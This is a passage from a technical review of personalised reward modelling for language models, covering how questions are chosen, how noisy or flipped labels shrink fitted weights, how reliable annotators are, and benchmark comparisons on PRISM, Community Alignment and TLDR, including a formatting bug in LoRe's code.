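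In simulations, 15 chosen questions gave the same accuracy as more than 40 random ones. A reward model trained on one user's answers alone needed over 500 comparisons to reach its full accuracy. Shenfeld and colleagues also used PReF to generate responses for the PRISM participants they simulated with GPT-4o. A language-model judge preferred these to unpersonalised responses 76.7% of the time after five answers and 80.2% after ten. When the model was instead prompted with instructions the participants had written for an AI system, its responses were preferred 61.9% of the time. PReF seems to need fewer answers than the reward-feature model, as we would expect, because it uses six or eight criteria, a ridge penalty and chosen questions instead of 32 criteria and random questions. But the experiments also had different users, so they aren't directly comparable.

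PReF's rule accounts for how uncertain the gap is but not for how informative the answer will be. If every plausible weight vector implies that the user will pick the first response, the answer provides no information, even if the size of the gap varies between vectors. *Mutual information* accounts for this by measuring how much the answer is expected to reduce our uncertainty about the weights. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) uses it to choose questions for a robot learning a person's preferences. Suppose two weight vectors are equally plausible. If both give the first response a 0.5 probability of being picked, the answer provides no information about which vector is right. If one gives it 0.95 and the other 0.05, our overall prediction is still 0.5, but the answer is expected to provide 0.71 bits out of a possible 1, because it will probably show which vector is right.

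Both rules depend on the Bradley–Terry model, in which a larger reward gap always makes the choice more reliable. In *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026) point out that people also give unreliable answers when two items are entirely dissimilar. This is a particular problem for PReF, whose rule favours pairs that are as different as possible because doubling a difference vector doubles its uncertainty. Nadagouda and colleagues use a model of choice that has low confidence when items are very similar or very dissimilar, and search for the pair with the most mutual information under that model.

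A user who wants only one good answer may not need to reveal all their weights. *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (2025) notes that methods of this kind often need many questions in practice. Its procedure generates a pool of responses to the user's prompt, has the user compare some of them, and returns one from the pool.

### How few questions could be enough

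In *Eliciting User Preferences for Personalized Multi-Objective Decision Making through Comparative Feedback*, Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2023) consider a user who never makes mistakes. The user has a non-negative weight on each of $k$ objectives and compares *policies*, which are complete plans of action, such as ways of driving to the airport. The user always picks the better policy, or answers "indistinguishable" if the reward gap is at most $\epsilon$. They prove that on the order of $k\log(k/\epsilon)$ chosen comparisons are enough to find a nearly optimal policy.

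The algorithm first finds a benchmark policy that the user values fairly highly. It then measures the value of other policies relative to the benchmark, using gambles between the benchmark and a policy that does nothing and has a value of zero. Suppose the benchmark is worth 4 to the user and another policy is worth 2.5. We ask the user to compare the second policy with a gamble that gives a 50% chance of the benchmark and a 50% chance of nothing. This gamble is worth 2, so the user prefers the second policy. We then raise the chance of the benchmark to 75%, which makes the gamble worth 3, and the user prefers the gamble. At 62.5%, the user can't distinguish them, so the second policy is worth 0.625 times as much as the benchmark. Repeating this for enough policies gives linear equations that determine the weights up to their overall scale.

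Each answer halves the range of possible ratios, so doubling the precision takes about one more question per objective. With noisy choices, doubling the precision of a weight takes four times as many questions. Most of the advantage of halving the range depends on the user never making a mistake, because one wrong answer permanently rules out the half that contains the true ratio.

Needing only a few questions also doesn't guarantee a small loss. Shao and colleagues' first theorem bounds the gap between the chosen policy and the best one by a term proportional to $\epsilon^{1/3}$ times a factor that grows exponentially with the number of independent objectives. Their second theorem removes the exponential factor by ignoring directions in which no available policy scores above a cutoff, which the developer must set in advance. In both cases, halving the bound requires a user who can detect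 differences eight times smaller. Whether a better dependence on $\epsilon$ is possible remains an open question.

Applying this to AI responses would mean asking people to compare a response with a gamble between another response and no response. For coffee, Shao and colleagues suggest a more natural version, diluting the benchmark with water.

### Why it helps when people judge the same pairs

We have assumed so far that the criteria are already good, which depends on how the training labels were spread across people. In PRISM, no two people judged the same pair. Suppose every pair's difference vector is unknown, and Ana and Ben have judged no pairs in common. We can reverse the signs of all Ana's weights and of the difference vectors for all her pairs without changing any prediction. If Ana's tastes were similar to Ben's before this change, they are opposite afterward. The change-of-basis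 ambiguity, which normally involves one matrix $R$ shared by all users, now allows a separate matrix for each user.

Overlap removes this freedom. If Ben has judged Ana's pairs too, reversing their difference vectors also changes the predictions for him, so we would have to reverse his weights along with hers. With six criteria, each pair adds six unknown numbers but only one label per judge. More than six people therefore have to judge a typical pair before the labels outnumber its unknowns, and noisy choices require even more judges.

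Computing the difference vectors from text, as LoRe does, reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. PRISM's participants wrote their own prompts, so people with different tastes also asked about different things. If those who ask about medicine tend to choose detailed answers, it is hard for the network to learn whether they like detail in general or whether most people want detail in medical answers. Having other people judge the same medical answers would help separate these explanations.

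Shenfeld and colleagues used GPT-4o's judgments to create the missing overlap. They kept only controversial prompts from PRISM and took one existing response to each. A language model then revised each response to suit a randomly chosen participant, which produced a pair of clearly contrasting responses. GPT-4o received participant profiles that included age, religion, stated values and preferences about AI behaviour. It saw every pair in both orders, to cancel any bias towards the first response.

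Fifty simulated judges per pair is plenty for six criteria, but their labels leave out any taste the survey didn't ask about. GPT-4o may also exaggerate how closely people's tastes follow their age or religion. The criteria PReF learns from these labels therefore describe how GPT-4o expects people to differ.

Collecting real overlap between annotators means covering fewer pairs, because 50 labels on one pair could have covered 50 different pairs. A compromise is to have many people judge a small common set and to use the remaining labels on pairs that only one person sees. Community Alignment is close to this design, since only some of its prompts have ten or more annotators.

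## Noisy labels and missing criteria

The Bradley–Terry model allows for only one kind of inconsistency, in which choices are nearly random between responses of similar reward and almost certain between responses of very different reward. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that the Gumbel noise behind the model must be independent and have the same scale for every annotator. Real errors often violate these assumptions, because some people are more careful than others and because one person's biases can affect many of their choices in the same way.

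| Source of the "noise" | Example | Same answer if we repeat the pair? | Effect on the fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | Ana clicks the wrong button | Usually not | Shrinks them |
| Inconsistency | Ana is torn between two good answers | Often not | None, because the model expects it |
| Carelessness | Ana clicks without reading | Half the time | Shrinks them |
| Habit | Ana favours whichever response comes first | Yes, if the order stays the same | Shrinks or distorts them |
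| Missing criterion | Ana likes humour, which nobody scored | Yes | Shrinks or distorts them |

*Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of annotator disagreement, separates systematic variation from random variation because a model can learn only the systematic kind. Habits and missing criteria are systematic. Barreto and colleagues simulated raters with none of these faults. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) simulates annotators with five faults at once: they weight some moments of a sequence more than others, choose partly at random, flip some labels by mistake, skip pairs in which neither option is good, and call close pairs equal.

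A habit of favouring the first response adds a constant $b$ to the reward gap $w \cdot d$, so the probability of picking that response is $\sigma(b + w \cdot d)$. With $b = 1$, the person picks the first of two equally good responses 73% of the time. If the order is random and the regression has no constant term, small weights are estimated at about 0.79 of their true size. Adding a constant term corrects this, unless the order is related to the criteria. For example, if the more detailed response always comes first, the habit can't be distinguished from a preference for detail.

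An annotator who picks the longer response out of habit produces the same preference data as one who wants long answers. Including length as a criterion keeps the habit from distorting the other weights. The developer can then set the weight on length to zero when choosing responses, but this also ignores the preference of users who do want long answers.

### What random flips do to the weights

Suppose each recorded label is the opposite of the person's choice with probability $\varepsilon$. A label for the first response can arise in two ways: the person chose it and no flip occurred, or the person chose the other one and a flip occurred. The probability of such a label is therefore

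$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(w\cdot d) + \varepsilon\,\big(1-\sigma(w \cdot d)\big) = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,\sigma(w\cdot d).$$

For small gaps, $\sigma(t)$ is about $\frac12 + \frac{t}{4}$, so the observed probability is about $\frac12 + (1-2\varepsilon)\frac{w \cdot d}{4}$. A person with no flips and weights of $(1-2\varepsilon)w$ would produce about the same probability, so with 15% flips, the fitted weights are about 0.7 times the true ones.

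Larger gaps shrink more, because flips prevent anyone from appearing more than 85% consistent:

| True reward gap | Picks the better response | Same, after 15% flips | Gap implied by the flipped labels | Share of the true gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 52% | 0.07 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 73% | 66% | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 95% | 82% | 1.49 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 99% | 85% | 1.70 | 0.34 |

Flips also make the estimates less precise. Near indifference, flipping 15% of the labels reduces the signal to 0.7 of its size and leaves the sampling noise unchanged. We therefore need $1/0.7^2 \approx 2$ times as many labels to estimate the weights with the same relative precision.

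When the criteria are fixed, flipped labels distort the estimated weights most on clear-cut pairs. Each comparison adds $(y-p)\,d$ to the slope of the log-likelihood, so a flip, which changes $y$ by 1, changes the slope by the full difference vector $d$. Clear-cut pairs tend to have large difference vectors. Flips on close pairs also mostly cancel, because about as many labels change from 1 to 0 as from 0 to 1. On average, flips change a pair's contribution to the slope by $-\varepsilon(2p-1)\,d$. If the only criterion is detail and its weight is 1.5, this change is about 240 times as large for a pair that differs by 2 as for a pair that differs by 0.1.

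### Why careless users seem to care less

Flip rates differ between annotators. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) models an annotator as judging some pairs carefully and labeling the rest by coin toss. A coin toss gives the wrong label half the time, so tossing a coin on 30% of pairs is equivalent to a 15% flip rate.

If Ana had a twin with the same tastes who labeled 60% of pairs by coin toss, the twin's flip rate would be 30%. Ana's estimated weights on detail and warmth are (1.5, −0.5), but the twin's would be roughly (0.6, −0.2). A developer comparing the two would wrongly conclude that the twin cares less than half as much about both criteria.

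*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) presents the coin-toss model alongside one in which carelessness multiplies the reward gap by a number between 0 and 1. On close pairs, multiplying the gap by 0.7 has the same effect as flipping 15% of the labels. But on a pair with a true gap of 5, an annotator whose gap is multiplied by 0.7 still picks the better response 97% of the time, compared with 85% for an annotator whose labels are flipped 15% of the time.

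Questions with an obvious answer can therefore expose coin tossing. A person whose answers are flipped 15% of the time would get all 20 such questions right only 4% of the time. These questions reveal very little about the person's tastes, though, and they don't help much with the second kind of carelessness, which looks the same as weak feelings in the person's choices.

### Experiments with swapped labels

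Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, measured how flipped labels affect ordinary reward models. Wu randomly swapped the labels on 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of 160,800 training pairs from HH. Wu then trained the small DeBERTa and the larger Gemma-2-2B on each version and tested them on unaltered labels.

The average reward gap between preferred and rejected responses fell to half its original size with 16% of labels swapped for DeBERTa and 33% for Gemma. The factor $1-2\varepsilon$ predicts 25%, which is the right order of magnitude but does not account for the large difference between the networks. Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point with 10% of labels swapped, and DeBERTa's stayed above 61% with up to 30% swapped. Shrinkage would produce this pattern, because multiplying every weight by 0.7 changes no rankings. A developer who checks only held-out accuracy can therefore miss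 a lot of label noise, and would be more likely to find it by checking the predicted probabilities.

The correlation between reward and length also rose, from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% swaps, so the network seems to have relied more on length as the labels became less informative. Wu used the reward models to choose the best of up to 64 responses and scored the choices with the model trained on unaltered labels. The benefit of choosing fell as the swaps increased and disappeared at 50%, although the model trained on those labels still gave its own choices higher scores as the number of candidates grew.

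One of Wu's results contradicts the derivation for clear-cut pairs. Swapping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest reward gaps nearly destroyed the reward signal in both networks, while swapping the 30% with the largest gaps left most of it intact. DeBERTa changed its ranking on 40% of test pairs after the small-gap swap and 23% after the large-gap swap. In a weighted sum with one fixed criterion and normally distributed differences, swapping the 30% with the largest gaps would instead reverse the sign of the weight, and swapping the 30% with the smallest would hardly matter.

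Wu suggests that close pairs contribute more to what a reward model learns. Another possible reason is that a network can change its criteria, so it can learn one pattern from the close pairs and another from the clear ones. The experiment tests neither explanation directly. The derivation still applies to fitting one person's weights over fixed criteria, but it is a poor guide to training a whole network.

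Noise that depends on how close the two responses are in reward may be easier to overcome with more data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) drew labels from the Bradley–Terry model, and 33.6% of the 300,000 labels favored the worse response. Rewards improved with scale in the same pattern as with noiseless labels, though the fit was slightly looser. The theory predicts this pattern for noisy labels only once there are more comparisons.

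### How often people repeat their own choices

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked people to compare responses to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. Ten participants returned after three days and rejudged 75 of the pairs without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response 68% of the time. The rate was 74% when they had first called it much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. Switching to "about the same" counted as a change, so the choices might look more consistent if participants had to pick one response. With only 75 pairs, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 57% to 79%.

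A repeat rate also limits how accurate any model of a person can be. If someone picks their usual favourite with probability $p$ on every pair, two independent answers agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, which is 0.68 when $p = 0.8$. If $p$ varies between pairs but the overall agreement rate is still 0.68, the average chance of picking the usual favourite is between 68% and 80%. So even a perfect model of these participants would predict at most about 80% of their choices.

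Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, repeated questions many more times. Participants decided which of two patients should receive a kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger study, 52 people answered enough questions to be included. They gave their own most common answer over 99% of the time on three pairs that almost everyone judged alike, and 86–88% of the time on three controversial pairs.

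The changes don't look careless, because people took longer over the answers that departed from their usual choice and changed their minds more when their own fitted weights gave the two patients similar scores. The Bradley–Terry model assumes the second pattern.

Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions on every possible pair of patients. For logistic regression, models fitted to two sessions from the same person gave different predictions on 15–17% of pairs. When they simulated a person who always followed the same rule, the predictions still differed on about 10% of pairs. More than half of the apparent instability could therefore come from fitting each model to about 60 answers, rather than from changing tastes.

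Instability can also be systematic. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* examined 683 cases in PRISM where an annotator had rated nearly identical material more than once. In 136 of them, the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. The paper then classified 44 of the inconsistent cases in which the prompt and response were identical. It judged that in 25 of these the annotator had no real preference to report. For example, one person rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100. Another 14 seemed to be opinions formed on the spot, depending on which consideration came to mind. The classified cases were all inconsistent ones, so these counts don't show how many PRISM ratings lack a real preference. A shift in ratings also might not change a comparison between two responses, since both scores might have moved together.

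In a second dataset, PluriHarms, the less consistent annotators rated prompts 13 points less harmful on average. Removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Symmetric flips wouldn't produce this systematic difference, so correcting for a flip rate wouldn't remove it.

People may also be unable to say why they made a choice. In another of Wu's experiments, 50 people each compared 20 pairs of AI responses and explained some of their choices. On four pairs, the explanation page showed the response the person had rejected and described it as the one they had chosen. Participants failed to notice the swap 91% of the time, and many wrote reasons for preferring the response they had rejected. This casts doubt on stated reasons, which Peng and colleagues used to work out which criteria mattered to a choice. It doesn't show that the original labels were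 wrong, because the swap didn't affect them.

### What annotators disagree about

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied disagreements in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, two datasets with several annotators per pair. They set aside cases in which everyone had only a slight preference or none, and found that annotators still disagreed about which response was better on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. They then read samples of these disagreements and recorded the causes, allowing more than one per disagreement.

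| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| How long or detailed the response should be | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

More than three quarters of the disagreements involved individual taste or an unclear request, though the samples were small and the researchers agreed with one another only moderately about the causes. The result still suggests that much of what a pooled reward model treats as noise is disagreement about criteria that can be named, most often length. People tend to favour longer responses on average, but Zhang and colleagues found that individuals often differ on how long a response should be. A list of criteria without length, like the one GPT-4o wrote for ELIP, may therefore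 miss the most common source of disagreement.

### What a missing criterion does to the others

Suppose a user's true weights are 0.5 on detail and 1.0 on length, and the model includes only detail. More detailed responses are usually longer. Let the difference in length be 0.8 times the difference in detail, plus a remainder $e$ that is unrelated to detail:

$$d_{\text{length}} = 0.8\,d_{\text{detail}} + e.$$

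The true reward gap is then

$$0.5\,d_{\text{detail}} + 1.0\,(0.8\,d_{\text{detail}} + e) = 1.3\,d_{\text{detail}} + e.$$

The model gives detail a weight near 1.3 because the weight includes the effect of the length that comes with detail. The remainder acts as extra noise and shrinks the estimate. If $e$ is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, dividing 1.3 by $\sqrt{1+\pi/8}$ gives a fitted weight of about 1.10. With a standard deviation of 2, the fitted weight is about 0.81.

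More labels reduce the uncertainty but don't correct the estimate, because each new label comes from the same mixture of detail and length. With 10,000 labels and detail differences that have a standard deviation of 1, the standard error is about 0.03. The developer would report a weight of 1.10, give or take 0.06, when the true weight is 0.5.

Predictions can still be accurate on pairs like those in the data, but they become wrong when the relationship between detail and length changes, for example when every candidate response has the same length. The weight on detail should then be 0.5, and a developer using 1.10 would give up too much on the other criteria to get more detail.

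The error also differs between users, because it depends on each user's weight on the missing criterion. Another user may have the same weight of 0.5 on detail but dislike length, with a weight of −1.0. That user's fitted weight on detail is near 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, before shrinkage, so the model gives opposite signs to two users who want detail equally.

### Weights that change with the topic

The weighted-sum model gives a person the same weights for every prompt. Suppose a user has a weight of 1.5 on detail for medical questions and −0.5 for casual conversation. If half the pairs come from each topic and the first response always has one unit more detail, the user picks it 60% of the time overall. A single weight fitted to these choices is about 0.40. A model with that weight always predicts the more detailed response and is correct 60% of the time, compared with 72% for a model with a separate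 weight for each topic.

A preference from one conversation may not apply in the next. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* gives the example of someone who once asked for explanations suited to their profession and now wants a general overview. The paper's results suggest that this matters in practice. Each participant compared a response that used stored information about them with one that didn't. Under ordinary instructions, they preferred the response with memories 39% of the time and the one without 42% of the time. When the model was instructed to use memories as much as possible, the figures were 35% and 49%.

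We can let a user's weights vary by topic by adding the product of each criterion and each topic as a new criterion. With 20 criteria and five topics, that makes 100 weights per user, far too many to estimate from a few dozen choices. We can instead give each user one main weight per criterion and put a ridge penalty on each topic's departure from that weight. The departures then stay near zero unless the user's choices clearly support them.

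A user's fitted weights may also differ between topics because the user chooses more consistently on some topics than on others. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) uses a model that gives each prompt its own noise level and divides the reward gap by it. We can estimate only the ratio of reward gap to noise from choices. If all of a user's weights are half as large for legal questions, the user may care less about those answers or find them harder to judge.

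### Preferences that don't add up

A weighted sum also assumes that each criterion contributes the same amount whatever the other scores are. Suppose a user values accuracy at 2 and likes warmth, worth 1, only in accurate answers. A warm but wrong answer is worth nothing to this user:

| Response | True reward |
|---|---|
| Wrong, cold | 0 |
| Wrong, warm | 0 |
| Accurate, cold | 2 |
| Accurate, warm | 3 |

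If all six pairs of these responses are equally common, the best weighted sum gives warmth a weight of about 0.47. It predicts that the user picks the warmer answer 62% of the time, whether both answers are wrong or both are accurate. The true figures are 50% for two wrong answers and 73% for two accurate ones.

Adding accuracy times warmth as a third criterion removes the error, because the reward is then a weighted sum of the three. But 20 criteria have 190 pairwise products. If many people share an interaction, a network can learn it as one criterion from their pooled choices. An interaction that only one person has must be estimated from that person's few labels.

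Some people apply criteria in order, for example by choosing the more accurate response and considering warmth only when accuracy is equal. A weighted sum can imitate this if the criteria have a limited number of levels and each weight is large enough to outweigh all the later criteria combined. Boerstler and colleagues simulated a person who followed such a rule, and the fits from different sessions still disagreed on one pair in ten. A ridge penalty makes the problem worse because it discourages the very large weights the rule requires.

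Other preferences fit no reward. If someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce all three choices, however many criteria we add. Peng and colleagues mention that a person may prefer a football to a basketball without caring about bounciness, colour, size or any other separate feature. A reward does exist in this case, but asking about the features won't help to find it.

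### Estimating how reliable each person is

The most direct remedy for unequal flip rates is to estimate one for each annotator. Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, introduced this approach, known as Crowd-BT, to rank documents and images from the judgments of many online workers. If $\Delta$ is the difference between two items' scores, worker $k$ picks the first item with probability

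$$q_k\,\sigma(\Delta) + (1-q_k)\,\sigma(-\Delta).$$

This is the flip formula with $\varepsilon = 1 - q_k$. A worker with $q_k = 0.5$ provides no information, and one with $q_k$ near 0 is almost always wrong, so the method can reverse that worker's labels. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) uses a table for each annotator instead of one number. The table gives the probability of each label (first, second or tie) for each possible true preference, so it can represent an annotator who too often labels clear preferences as ties.

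All these methods assume that there is one true ranking and that departures from it are errors. This is reasonable when annotators check facts, but not when their tastes differ. The problem is clearest in the signed version in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, which gives expert $k$ a trust value $\alpha_k$ and uses the probability $\sigma(\alpha_k \Delta)$. Mathematically, this is a personalised reward model with one learned criterion, and $\alpha_k$ is the person's weight on it. Suppose eight annotators like short answers and two like long ones. A personalised model would represent these as opposite tastes, while the trust model would treat the eight as reliable and the two as always wrong. The method found the correct orientation in about 99% of simulations in which most experts were reliable, but in this example it would impose the majority's taste.

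*RE-PO* (2025) may have this problem with real annotators. It lowers its reliability estimates for people whose labels keep disagreeing with the model's current preferences, and it describes a group of such people in MultiPref as noisy. Zhang and colleagues found that most disagreements in the same dataset involved taste or unclear requests, so some of these annotators may just have unusual tastes.

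A developer can estimate a flip rate alongside each person's own weights, which avoids treating minority tastes as errors. This works in principle because flips limit how consistent a person can be on clear-cut pairs, but 20 labels are unlikely to be enough for a reliable estimate. A flip rate also doesn't capture reliability that varies with the subject. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, makes this criticism of models that use a single number for each annotator's reliability in all contexts.

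### Losses that tolerate flips

If we know the flip rate, we can put the flip formula directly into the likelihood, which limits the influence of any one surprising label. If the current weights give the chosen response a reward 5 lower than the rejected one, ordinary logistic regression pushes the weights by 0.99 times the difference vector. With $\varepsilon = 0.15$ in the likelihood, the push is only 0.03 times that vector, because a flip is now a much more plausible explanation for the label than a real choice.

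The log-likelihood is then no longer concave, so the fit can stop at a local maximum. The method can also ignore real preferences. If the early estimates of a new user's weights are wrong, that user's most informative choices are the surprising ones, and the modified likelihood treats them as probable mistakes.

*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) uses a second model to predict each pair's flip rate from features of the pair, and reverses the label when the predicted rate is high enough. In tests with up to 40% artificial flips, this model used only length-based features, to imitate a developer who doesn't know what causes the flips. With personal data, such a correction could be harmful. If most people prefer longer responses, it might reverse the labels of people who prefer short ones.

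### Ties, strength and repeated questions

Forcing a person to choose between two equally good responses produces a random label. Letting them answer "about the same", "slightly better" or "much better" avoids this and shows which labels deserve more trust. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* found that people repeated their "much better" choices more often, and trained its reward model only on those choices.

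*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) uses all the levels. It places thresholds along the scale of reward gaps and learns their positions along with the reward. If the thresholds for a tie are −0.5 and 0.5, the probability of a tie is $\sigma(0.5 - g) - \sigma(-0.5 - g)$ for a gap of $g$. That probability is 24% for equally good responses and 11% for a gap of 2.

The paper tested this on HelpSteer2's seven levels by corrupting the labels. Moving every label by one level made little difference, because the thresholds could move too. Replacing labels with random ones lowered performance gradually. According to the paper, the reward model did as well with 25% random labels as with the original ones, and it still learned something useful with 50%. Like Wu, the paper trained one reward for everybody on thousands of labels, so neither experiment shows how well a fit to one person's 20 or 30 choices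 would tolerate noise. Each person would also need their own thresholds, since one person's "much better" may be another's "slightly better".

Strength labels can help separate strong feelings from low noise, but only under strict conditions. Khorasani and colleagues treat each label as a known margin that the reward gap should exceed. Suppose that, for one prompt, A should beat B by 1, B should beat C by 1, and A should beat C by 2. Fixed scores of 2, 1 and 0 fit these margins, so the margins don't determine the noise level. If A should instead beat C by only 1, no fixed scores fit all three margins, and the noise level becomes identifiable. This result assumes that we already know the model's noise-adjusted gaps, which we can't observe directly from real choices. Most prompts in their data had only one pair of responses, which is never enough to identify the noise level.

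Repeating questions measures an annotator's inconsistency directly. Saravanan and colleagues proved that repeated questions with an option to abstain can distinguish inconsistency from stable disagreement and indifference. Repetition is an inefficient way to improve the estimate of one person's weights. Asking about the same pair three times and taking the majority answer reduces a 15% flip rate to 6%, but asking about three different pairs usually provides more information because they can cover three directions.

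Repeated labels can help a developer find a habit or a missing criterion, but they can't correct it, since the user will repeat those choices too. If a user gives the same answer every time and the model confidently predicts the other, the answer is unlikely to be a slip, and the developer can look for a property that such pairs share.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* automates a similar search. It shows a language model ten comparisons with people's choices and asks for ten criteria that could explain them. Five rounds produce about 50 criteria, which another step merges into about 12. A single weight vector over these criteria, fitted to some participants, predicted 72.8% of other participants' clear preferences, compared with 59.6% for a language model that judged the responses directly. People repeated their own clear preferences 73.9% of the time, so personal weights could improve on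 the shared weights' accuracy by at most about 12 points, and possibly much less.

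## Tests on real people

Simulated users usually have strong, steady tastes that a short list of criteria can describe. Real people may be less consistent and more like one another, so only tests on their choices can show whether personal weights are worth estimating. Most of these tests use the PRISM, Community Alignment or Reddit TLDR datasets.

### How many labels each person gave

PRISM has many people but few labels from each. *PRISM-X*, a follow-up study by Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), reports that PRISM's 1,500 participants held 8,011 conversations. They rated up to four responses to an opening prompt of their own, continued with the model they had rated highest, and rated two more responses at each later turn. The models had instructions to keep responses under 50 words. This kept people from simply favouring longer responses, but it also removed much of the variation in length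 and format, the two most common causes of disagreement in *Diverging Preferences*.

Community Alignment has more labels per person. For most of their tests, Eldagla and colleagues sampled 200 of its English-language annotators, who had a median of 225 pairs each. Each choice counts as three pairs, so that median represents about 75 choices.

Reddit TLDR records which of two summaries of a Reddit post a worker preferred. Bose and colleagues kept the 40 workers who had judged at least 50 pairs. These workers averaged about 4,000 pairs each, but the tests use only a small part of this data. The last column of the table below shows how many labels Bose and colleagues used for each new user on PRISM and TLDR, and how many Eldagla and colleagues used on Community Alignment.

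| Dataset | People tested | Labels available per person | Labels used to fit a new user |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,286 | About 7 conversations (mean) | About 4 |
| Community Alignment | 200 | 225 (median) | 5 to 50 |
| Reddit TLDR | 40 | About 4,000 (mean) | 50 |

### LoRe's scores and a formatting error

In 2025, Bose and colleagues reported that LoRe predicted 71.0% of held-out choices on PRISM, compared with 62.5% for a pooled reward model using the same embeddings. On TLDR, with 150 labels from each training worker, LoRe scored 66.5% and the pooled model 63.7%.

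After fitting weights to about four choices from each new user in PRISM, LoRe correctly predicted 71.0% of their other choices, the same share as for users in the training data. This is surprisingly good, because the rough formula for small samples gives a typical error of 1.6 in the predicted reward gap when fitting even two weights to four choices.

In 2026, Eldagla and colleagues described an error in the released LoRe code, which stored each chosen response as plain text but each rejected response as a list. The reward model therefore received the rejected text wrapped in brackets and quotation marks, and every difference vector contained the same extra component, the difference between clean and bracketed text. A weight on that component predicts every choice by every user, including users left out of training, without any information about what they like.

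When Eldagla and colleagues formatted both responses the same way, held-out accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the reward model before any fitting. They attribute the higher published scores to this error, citing private correspondence with Bose and colleagues. But the 98% comes from their own run of the released code, whereas the published figure is 71.0%, so we can't work out how much of LoRe's 8.5-point lead came from the formatting. A pooled model could use the brackets just as easily, so it is unclear why LoRe would have gained more from them. It is also unclear whether the error affected the TLDR scores.

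The code also wrongly treated a vector from an internal layer of the original reward model as the model's output layer. This may be why Bose and colleagues reported only 56.8% for that model on TLDR, while Cai and colleagues measured 62.6%.

Cai and colleagues compared the same methods on the same two datasets and got quite different results. The TLDR columns show results for 150 labels per training worker.

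| Method | PRISM, Bose and colleagues | PRISM, Cai and colleagues | TLDR, Bose and colleagues | TLDR, Cai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward model | 58.0% | 59.5% | 56.8% | 62.6% |
| Pooled reward model | 62.5% | 64.4% | 63.7% | 68.1% |
| VPL | 61.4% | 64.3% | 63.1% | 67.8% |
| PAL | 64.9% | 61.5% | 64.1% | 66.5% |
| LoRe | 71.0% | 63.0% | 66.5% | 68.6% |
| Meta Reward Modeling | Not tested | 64.9% | Not tested | 69.3% |

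In the newer comparison, LoRe is 1.4 points behind the pooled model on PRISM and 0.5 points ahead on TLDR. Cai and colleagues' Meta Reward Modeling leads the pooled model by 0.5 points on PRISM and 1.2 on TLDR. Their best published scores are slightly higher, at 65.3% and 69.7%, but those use embeddings from a newer reward model, so part of that lead isn't due to personalisation.

It is not known which later papers reused LoRe's preprocessing code. Cai and colleagues followed LoRe's filtering and splits, and may also have used its formatting. But their score of about 64% would be hard to explain if the brackets revealed the answer to every pair, so the error probably had little effect on their results.

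### Separating shared and personal tastes

A personalised model can beat the original reward model just by learning what most people in the dataset like. Eldagla and colleagues designed Reward Basis Decomposition (RBD) to separate this gain from the gain due to personal weights. Like the mixed logit, it splits each user's weights into population weights and a deviation:

$$r_u(x,y) = e(x,y)^\top V(\bar w + \delta_u).$$

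RBD learns the criteria $V$, the population weights $\bar w$ and all the deviations $\delta_u$ together, by maximum likelihood with two penalties:

$$\lambda_{\text{pop}}\lVert V\bar w\rVert^2 + \lambda_\delta\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_u \lVert V\delta_u\rVert^2.$$

Shrinking the weights and enlarging the criterion scores reduces the penalty in PReF but not here, because these penalties apply to reward directions, which stay the same under a change of basis. After the fit, we can measure how much the personal weights contribute to accuracy by setting every $\delta_u$ to zero and recording any drop.

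On Community Alignment, the original reward model predicted 64.0% of held-out choices. RBD scored 3.0 points higher, averaged over ranks from 5 to 20 and five random seeds. The corrected LoRe scored 3.2 points lower than the original model. LoRe fitted 99.5% of its training choices, so it had mostly memorised them, while RBD fitted 72.5%. The penalties seem to explain most of the difference.

None of RBD's gain came from the personal weights. Setting the deviations to zero changed accuracy by 0.07 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 0.19 across ranks and seeds. In case the penalty on deviations was too strong, Eldagla and colleagues tried nine strengths, including zero, and found no benefit at any of them. They also found no benefit for the 141 users with at least 200 pairs or the 37 with at least 250. On both PRISM and Community Alignment, a user's own reward direction predicted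 their choices about as well as another randomly chosen user's direction did.

Personal weights didn't help new users either. Eldagla and colleagues fitted the criteria and population weights to 140 users, froze them, and estimated only a deviation for each of the other 60. The last column gives the average difference and its spread over three seeds.

| Pairs from each new user | Population weights only | With personal deviation | Difference in points |
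|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% | −1.2 ± 1.3 |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% | −1.1 ± 1.0 |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% | −0.3 ± 0.4 |
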